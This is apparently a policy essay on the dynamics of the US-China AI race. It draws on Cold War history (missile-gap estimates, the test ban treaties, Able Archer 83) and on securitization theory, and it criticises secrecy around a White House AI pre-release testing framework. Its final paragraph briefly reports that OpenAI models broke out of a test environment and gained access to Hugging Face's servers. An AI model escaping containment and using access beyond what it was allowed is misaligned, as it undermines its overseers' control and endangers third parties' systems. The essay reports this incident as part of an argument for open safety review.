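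These pressures did not distort every estimate. In the same document, the agencies put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, essentially unchanged from June, because the new evidence confirmed their earlier view. The Soviet Union had built many of those missiles, and analysts had a good deal of other information about them.

Soviet scientists also overestimated their rival's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that biologists in the Soviet weapons programme said fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance before safety, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The apparent cause was a missing air filter, but nobody has shown that its absence was linked to the supposed American programme.

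### Underestimates

American experts were just as wrong about the first Soviet atomic bomb, but in that case they underestimated Soviet progress. Houghton writes that they considered 1953 the earliest probable date, almost four years after the actual test in August 1949. Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and the surprise gave later analysts a reason to err toward overestimating.

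The Germans, by contrast, underestimated their rivals. The British were holding physicists from the German project at a country house when news of Hiroshima arrived, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had built an atomic bomb. Underestimating the Americans probably made Germany's programme less dangerous, because its scientists felt little urgency.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union built. He found that after the missile gap proved false, officials repeatedly forecast too few Soviet ICBMs. States therefore do not always exaggerate a rival's progress, and the bomber and missile gaps are famous because those mistakes were large and politically useful.

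### How far China is behind in AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that came close to the best American systems and caused stock markets to fall. Since then, observers have often described China as level with the United States or about to be. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

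Researchers who measure the gap in time have usually found that it is several months. Using an index that combines many tests, the research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. In 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese and can be downloaded by anyone, had been four months behind the best closed models since January.

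The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI (2026) found that it was about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. In the earlier example, replacing eight months with two increases the tolerated risk from 0.15 to 0.55.

Part of the difference comes from which tests the evaluators used. V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on an unpublished test that involved rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and once all the best models score above 90%, a test can hardly distinguish them. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to dismiss them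 as selective. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American success. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was "trailing far behind". Epoch AI's similar average is therefore useful support.

Percentages like 2.7% are also difficult to interpret. Stanford's 2025 edition took its comparison from ratings based on which of two answers people preferred, and such ratings have no natural zero. CAISI's scale has no natural zero either. CAISI scores GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800, a gap of 37%. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would reduce the gap to 20% without changing the difference in ability.

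Kimi K3's results varied by subject. Moonshot considered it comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). It ranked first on a web design test but, as The Decoder reports, solved only about 39% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some American models scored close to 90%. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall and probably six.

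Rankings also change quickly. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by September. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had taken 93 days to match an earlier American one but still trailed the leaders by 11 or 12 points on the index cited by ABC News.

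A gap of four to nine months is small compared with the missile gap errors, and a government that believed it was level with China would not be badly wrong. But the gap is long enough for a few months of additional tests. These figures cover only released models, so they could misstate the gap if companies in one country hold back more advanced systems than companies in the other.

### What would happen to the gap if the leader slowed down

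The formula requires the chance of winning after a delay, which depends on how fast the rival would advance during it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, data and talent and those that come from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

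If distillation is important, a trailing country should slow down as it approaches the leader, because it runs out of better answers to copy. Suppose China is eight months behind and would advance at half its present speed without new American models. If American companies paused, China would need 16 months to catch up, so a six-month pause would be much less risky than the eight-month gap suggests.

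Nobody knows how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from training on American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but also that some analysts credit greater efficiency. Chinese companies have a reason to be efficient because they have less computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers combined.

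### Whether China is racing for AGI

China could be close behind and still not be trying to reach AGI first. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI or superintelligence, and warned that American talk of such a race could help create one. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and other sectors, and are not aiming for AGI.

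Others reply that Chinese companies have announced more ambitious goals. DeepSeek says its aim is AGI, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, spoke of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Chinese leaders have also called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. A government could run a secret AGI programme, or decide to start one once its companies came close to building AGI.

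These replies show that some Chinese companies want AGI, but not that the state has organised a race for it. A company could still reach AGI without a government plan, as American companies are trying to do. But a state programme could command far more money and chips than any single company, so an American official who wrongly assumed that such a programme existed would expect China to catch up sooner.

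The formula gives a rough idea of how much this dispute matters. Suppose officials think China is two months behind, but put the chance that anyone there is racing to build the system at only 30%. If nobody is, the United States can wait and still be first. Taking both possibilities into account, its chance of winning after the tests is about 73%, compared with 9% if China is certainly racing, and its tolerated risk falls from 0.55 to 0.16. Being wrong about China's aims could therefore increase the accepted danger about as much as mistaking an eight-month lead for a two-month one. This matters in practice because American officials have cited the race with China to justify looser AI rules.

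### Why better information may not reduce the danger

Accurate information lowers the risk officials accept when it shows that a rival is further away than they feared, and raises it when the rival is closer than they thought. Suppose officials think the rival is equally likely to be two or eight months away. Without further information, they tolerate a risk of about 0.35, halfway between the 0.15 they would accept at eight months and the 0.55 they would accept at two.

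| Chance of disaster if the state skips the tests | Without better information | If it learns the rival is eight months away | If it learns the rival is two months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Skips the tests | Tests | Skips the tests |
| 40% | Tests | Tests | Skips the tests |

If the state's own system has a 30% chance of causing disaster, better information cuts the average risk the state accepts from it from 30% to 15%. If the chance is 40%, better information raises the average from zero to 20%, because officials who would otherwise have waited now have a 50% chance of learning that the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects when both competitors can respond.

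Publicly correcting an overestimate also affects the rival. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. The speech was accurate and reassured Americans, but it also showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. Some historians think this encouraged him to put medium-range missiles in Cuba the following year, to make up quickly for the ICBMs he lacked.

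## Restraint after near-catastrophe in the nuclear era

The Cuban missile crisis probably brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to nuclear war than any other event. Less than ten months after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the two governments had agreed to set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. This sequence suggests that a bad enough fright can slow a race, although Tan's model predicts that fright alone would not.

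A *near-catastrophe* is an event that came close to causing mass harm and that people recognised as such at the time or later. Agreements followed the Castle Bravo test of 1954 and a war scare in 1983. But an agreement that follows a near-catastrophe may have other causes, so the event helped bring it about only if it changed what leaders were willing to accept.

### Castle Bravo and the testing moratorium

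In May 1954, American military analysts calculated that the Castle Bravo test had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). That month, President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He thought accepting a pause in testing would improve the country's image and embarrass the Russians. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, denied that fallout harmed health. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that the United States needed tests to stay ahead.

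Testing sped up over the next four years, with the United States going from 6 tests in 1954 to 77 in 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put Washington under great pressure to do the same. That month a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower that the United States would probably be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. A ban would therefore help preserve an American lead.

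Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried to finish more tests first. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that in July Eisenhower had been inclined to let the commission add any tests it really needed to the series under way.

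The moratorium covered only nuclear tests. Eisenhower proposed it in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, where he described a halt to testing as "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament". While it lasted, the American stockpile tripled, from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to 22,200 in 1961.

Negotiators failed to turn the pause into a treaty, mainly because they could not agree on how to check for secret underground tests. In January 1959 the Americans presented new data suggesting that such tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

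The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. A Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American counterpart that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. The United States had by then carried out nearly 200 tests, while Usatchev put the Soviet total at 70. The moratorium had preserved this gap, which the Soviet Union wanted to close.

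In the summer of 1961, Kennedy's scientific advisers told him there was no urgent need to test. He ordered tests anyway after the third Soviet explosion, and later asked his ambassador to the United Nations, "What choice did we have?" He wanted the first American explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, which the Americans estimated at 100 kilotons or more, but the American test yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The two countries carried out about 245 tests from September 1961 to the end of 1962, compared with about 275 in all the years up to 1958.

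Castle Bravo contributed to the pause in nuclear testing, but slowly and through public opinion. Eisenhower feared isolation and an endless arms race more than fallout, and he acted only when his advisers thought stopping would favour the United States.

### The missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

Kennedy and Khrushchev were both afraid during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, Kennedy (1962) wrote in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* that both of them had known events were close to becoming unmanageable. His adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled in a memoir that Kennedy had put the chance of war between one in three and even. On 26 October, Khrushchev had compared the crisis to a knot that would tighten as both sides pulled on the rope.

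The danger was greater than Kennedy knew. Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an American invasion. American officials learned this only decades later.

The *hotline*, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, addressed the communication delays both leaders had just experienced. One of Khrushchev's letters had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and Kennedy wrote his reply of 28 October after a Soviet broadcast but before the official text had arrived. The two governments agreed to set up the link in June 1963. It gave neither side an advantage, did not limit weapons and did not require inspectors.

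A test ban took more bargaining. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that with the Cuban crisis over, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He accepted two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Americans wanted eight to ten. By the following spring the Soviets were offering three and the Americans were asking for seven, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, and the gap narrowed no further.

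The difference between three and seven was not trivial. An earlier American proposal of 20 inspections would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors expected in the Soviet Union each year, or about 20 in 100. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among 100 tremors and inspectors chose which tremors to investigate at random. Their chance of reaching at least one of the tests would be 68% with 20 inspections, 31% with seven and 14% with three. (In practice they would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, and American research had by then found fewer Soviet earthquakes to confuse with tests.)

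Khrushchev also objected to inspectors because, he told the British ambassador, they would be spies. He later wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness. Gilpatric's speech in October 1961 had already exposed Khrushchev's bluff about missile numbers, and inspectors could have revealed more.

Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for on-site inspections, because each country could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water or in space with its own instruments. Khrushchev proposed this limited ban in a speech on 2 July 1963. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text within about ten days, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

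The missile crisis cannot explain the content of the test ban treaty. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered almost the same ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and Khrushchev had rejected it. He kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963, several months after the crisis.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other motives for agreeing to the test ban treaty. Burr and Montford describe Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and above all his fear of a Chinese bomb. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was getting worse, and the treaty let him isolate Beijing as one of the few governments that refused to sign. Both leaders faced public anger about fallout. In June 1963, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union in a speech that Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt.

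Burr and Montford nevertheless conclude that the dangers of the crisis made both sides more interested in a test ban. Khrushchev linked the crisis to a test ban in his December letter, which supports their conclusion. The crisis probably made both leaders want an agreement, and their other interests determined which agreement they could accept.

### What the treaty left alone

The United States risked little by signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that a ban on atmospheric tests would let American laboratories continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The heads of the armed forces demanded continued testing and better monitoring in return for their support. The government also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, which had cost at least $1.6 billion by 1993. Any signatory could withdraw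 if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued testing for almost three more decades. The United States carried out 300 tests by the end of 1962 and 730 from 1963 onwards. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 and 495 in the same periods. France and China, which did not sign the treaty, continued to test in the atmosphere.

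The table gives total warheads. The American figures are official, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1,700 | 150 |
| 1958 | 7,300 | 900 |
| 1961 | 22,200 | 2,500 |
| 1963 | 28,100 | 4,200 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 1991 | 19,000 | 29,000 |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended the superpowers' contribution to fallout, which harmed people in every country, but it did not slow the arms race that had produced it. The American stockpile rose to about 31,000 warheads in 1967 before it began to fall, and the Soviet stockpile grew almost tenfold between 1963 and 1986. By making underground tests routine, the treaty may have helped the competition continue.

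### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

In the autumn of 1983, NATO was about to install American missiles in Western Europe that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. That same month, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report. In November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

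Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander to watch them but not to raise the alert level of American aircraft. He later learned from an intercepted message that one Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a 1989 memorandum, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), he admitted he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

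The memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group outside the intelligence agencies. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", and that some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or retaliate against one. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats the board's report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

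Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* uses archives in former Soviet allies and interviews with Soviet officials to argue instead that Moscow did not fear an imminent attack. The claim that it did depends heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain. Nobody has found the urgent telegram he remembered. The Soviet project that supposedly raised the alarm, a computerised search for signs of a Western attack, was still in development. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance.

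Miles also points to what Soviet leaders did. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting about the airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. The air units ended their alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the simulated use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who expected a real attack under cover of the exercise would have been very unlikely to end the alert then.

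This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering a nuclear strike, but weaker evidence that nothing could have gone wrong lower in the chain of command. Many Soviet military and intelligence records remain closed, and some officials who didn't recognise the name Able Archer remembered that the larger series of exercises it was part of was dangerous. If Perroots had recommended a matching alert, commanders on each side would have seen the other side preparing aircraft for war.

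The State Department judged in 2021 that the reason for the Soviet alert remained unclear. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the department later deleted the Perroots memorandum and other records from its published history, after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release an original copy.

### From the war scare to the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. They kept their long-range missiles, bombers and submarines, and the nuclear material from the warheads. Most of the fall in total warheads after 1986 came from other decisions.

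There was less diplomacy at first after the war scare. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva arms talks in November 1983, when the new American missiles began to arrive, and new talks opened only in March 1985, according to the State Department. President Reagan had proposed the treaty's main idea, that both sides give up missiles of this kind, before the scare, in November 1981, and Moscow had refused.

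Reagan became more concerned about Soviet fears. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. Jones and colleagues report that in June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet military activity, he called the events "really scary". The National Security Archive also quotes him as wanting to discuss face to face with Soviet leaders whether they were scared of the United States.

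Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied that the scare had changed the president's policy. In McFarlane's account, which the State Department published, Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. He thought the Soviets were either oddly paranoid or pretending to be afraid. Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane on how seriously Reagan took those fears, though not necessarily on when he had planned to negotiate. Reagan's alarm also had other sources. In October, before the exercise, he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

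The change on the Soviet side is harder to trace to 1983. Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, warned an American visitor that summer that war could start through miscalculation, but he died in February 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed the treaty, took power in March 1985 and later confirmed that Able Archer had never come to his attention. He had other reasons to want an agreement, including a weak economy. He wrote in 2006 that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had opened his eyes to the consequences of nuclear power.

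In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on American missile defence as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, which made the INF Treaty possible. His different aims as a new leader explain this concession better than the 1983 Able Archer exercise, which he had not heard about. The war scare may have made Reagan more willing to respond.

### Alarms without agreements

On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established that radars and satellites had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice produced similar warnings, and bomber crews started their engines.

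Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the 1979 alarm, but Washington rejected the complaint and no agreement followed. The United States moved its software tests to a separate site and improved its error checks, which reduced its risk without Soviet help. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ruined relations. In each alarm, American officers found the mistake before a president had to decide anything.

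The United States and the Soviet Union also reached agreement without a comparable crisis to prompt them. In September 1971 they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which came out of wider arms talks. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to tell the other at once about accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion and about unidentified objects on its warning systems, if these could lead to war. They also agreed to give notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. On the same day they agreed to improve the hotline with satellites.

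### The conditions for restraint

Four conditions help to explain which measures the superpowers accepted, although only the test ban and the hotline clearly met all of them.

| Measure | Danger felt by both leaders | Limited measure | Checks by each side's own means | Little loss of relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958 | Partly, through public anger | Yes | Not for small underground tests | No, for the Soviet Union |
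| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | None needed | Yes |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | No recent shock | Yes | Few needed | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Disputed | Yes | No, inspectors | Yes, on balance |

The table covers only five measures, chosen because the governments accepted them, so it cannot prove that any condition is necessary. It does show that not every agreement requires shared fear, and that each measure left most of the arms race unrestricted.

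The INF Treaty is an exception on verification because Gorbachev accepted inspectors at missile bases and outside a missile factory, which Khrushchev would never have allowed. Monitoring that each side can do on its own therefore matters most when leaders are secretive and hostile. Although the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, the treaty removed American missiles that could strike Soviet territory within minutes. The Soviet missiles it eliminated could not reach most of the United States.

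Even if a danger has caused no comparable shock, as with loss of control of an advanced AI system, rivals could still choose a limited measure that hardly affects their relative position. How they could verify compliance depends on the technology. Instruments outside a country can detect an atmospheric explosion. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing, so a limit on AI training would probably need inspectors or some new kind of monitoring.

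The hardest part is making both leaders feel a danger that neither has lived through. Leaders can fear something that hasn't happened, as Reagan did after seeing a film and Andropov did when he worried about miscalculation before Able Archer, but neither man slowed his country's weapons programmes because of that fear. The 1971 agreement is probably the best guide to what rivals would accept without a shock. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other about accidents, but they continued to build weapons.

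## How national-security framing removes safety questions from debate

A shared danger can slow a race only if leaders treat the technology itself as the threat. More often they treat the rival as the threat, which can lead to *securitization*, or presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures replace ordinary debate. Securitization can lead officials to accept more danger even if their opinion of the rival stays the same, because fewer people can tell them they have underestimated the risk.

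Suppose an AI system has a serious flaw, and each outside reviewer has an independent 20% chance of noticing it. If secrecy cuts the number of reviewers from twelve to three, the chance that at least one notices the flaw falls from 93% to 49%. But secrecy doesn't always make detection less likely. If three government reviewers have full access to the system and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 94%.

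### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They describe securitization as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*. It has four parts:

- a speaker with enough authority to be believed, such as a president
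- a *referent object*, the thing the speaker says is threatened, usually the state
- an audience that has to accept the claim, such as voters, legislators or judges
- an exceptional measure that the threat is supposed to justify, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

If the audience rejects the claim, the attempt fails.

Whether people see a danger as a security issue depends on more than its size. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies the theory to AI, imagines a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, many would consider it reasonable to bomb the launch site.

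### Threats to a nation and threats to humanity

*Macrosecuritization* is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) restates securitization theory's original argument that this is less common because states can easily portray one another as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

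The political scientist Nathan Sears used this idea to explain why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. His dissertation examined attempts to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the negotiations for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. According to its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, great powers can agree on extraordinary action when they see humanity as the thing to protect, but when each is protecting its own nation, they fear each other more than the shared danger. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the people promoting each view had at home, and what leaders believed about the threat.

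In the terms of the race models, national securitization emphasises enmity, while securitization on behalf of humanity emphasises the shared catastrophe. The same fact can support either framing. For example, a warning that AI could soon make decisive weapons can be used to argue for stopping everyone from building it or for building it first.

Rival states sometimes cooperate against shared dangers. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear non-proliferation as at least partial successes. But the Soviet Union secretly kept its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, so a government can accept that a weapon threatens humanity and still prepare to use it.

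The failure to control the atomic bomb has another explanation. Rendall, in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, points out that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity at all. President Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had organised their defences around nuclear weapons and found them hard to give up. On this account, leaders didn't have to silence anyone, because people didn't initially agree about the danger.

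Sears's explanation could also become circular. If a historian's only evidence that leaders put the nation first is that they refused to cooperate, putting the nation first cannot explain the refusal. The historian needs separate evidence of what leaders believed, preferably from before the decision.

### How officials talk about AI

American officials and companies have often described AI as a contest for national survival or dominance. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. They also quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar statements, including Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 about "hostile foreign adversaries" using AI as a weapon. It also quotes Amazon, which told the government that "technological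 dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security, though the company would presumably want open markets even without Chinese competition in AI.

*Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity. Someone replied to a reader who disliked the essay's rhetoric that its main points were factual claims, and that critics should explain which ones were false. The reply is fair, because frequent mentions of national security would be appropriate if China really were about to gain a decisive advantage.

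Studies of official documents give a less warlike picture than the speeches do. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps how concepts such as safety relate to one another in American, Chinese and European policy texts from 2023 to 2025. It finds that American texts mainly treat AI as a system to optimise, which fits a preference for markets, while Chinese texts treat it as part of the social and technical infrastructure that the state manages. All three governments use words like "safety" and "risk", but their rules differ so much that Guo and Zhang call them mutually unintelligible. Washington and Beijing could therefore sign a joint statement on AI safety and mean different things by it.

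*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compared statements by policymakers and the technical experts who inform them. Experts in both countries seemed to recognise some of the same concrete dangers. But the paper deliberately collected statements about safety and left competition for future work, so it couldn't compare how much weight officials gave to each. It does show that people in both countries were publicly discussing extreme risks while politicians talked about a race.

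### What leaves open debate

Securitization can restrict at least four ordinary ways of finding mistakes: published evaluations, scrutiny by legislators, public consultation and contact between scientists.

In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks for publication to continue as far as possible, partly because CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. CAISI and its British counterpart did publish an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 after its release in July, so any ban was partial. If officials published tests of Chinese models while withholding tests of American ones, the public would hear about China's progress without learning about faults in American models.

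Legislators cannot improve a programme's rules without seeing them. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and government share information about software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Congress had not seen the programme's terms when it then had to decide whether to renew the legal protections on which the programme relied. The group also objects that companies outside the programme, independent evaluators and the public could not comment on the rules because they could not read them.

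The loss of scientific contact is harder to measure. In the experiment described earlier, American policymakers showed low support for joint research with Chinese partners, which suggests one way this loss could happen. Contact matters because outsiders can find mistakes. For years they could not do so with the Air Force's estimates of Soviet earthquakes, because the estimates were secret.

### The withheld testing framework

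An executive order of 2 June 2026 required American agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Developers who took part would give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" could then use it early. The order also created a classified process for measuring models' abilities, but Protect Democracy points out that it did not call for the framework itself to be classified.

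On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the White House's AI framework was finished, but that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left researchers and American allies to guess what the framework contained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models.

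Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. That month the government released 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus described them as revealing the framework "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but in a letter of 30 October, which became public in early November, the government still refused to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

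Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
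| 28 messages naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

More than three quarters of the pages identify companies' customers, which a government might keep confidential even without a rival. The seven-page framework matters most for safety. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so either officials classified at least part of the framework after 3 August or the official who called it unclassified was mistaken.

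The case has most of the parts of a securitization. The White House, as the speaker, says the nation is in danger and withholds the rules as the exceptional measure. But part of the audience has not accepted the claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by groups as different as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

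Secrecy also keeps safety researchers from checking whether the review covers the right dangers. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy notes that nobody outside the process can tell whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure.

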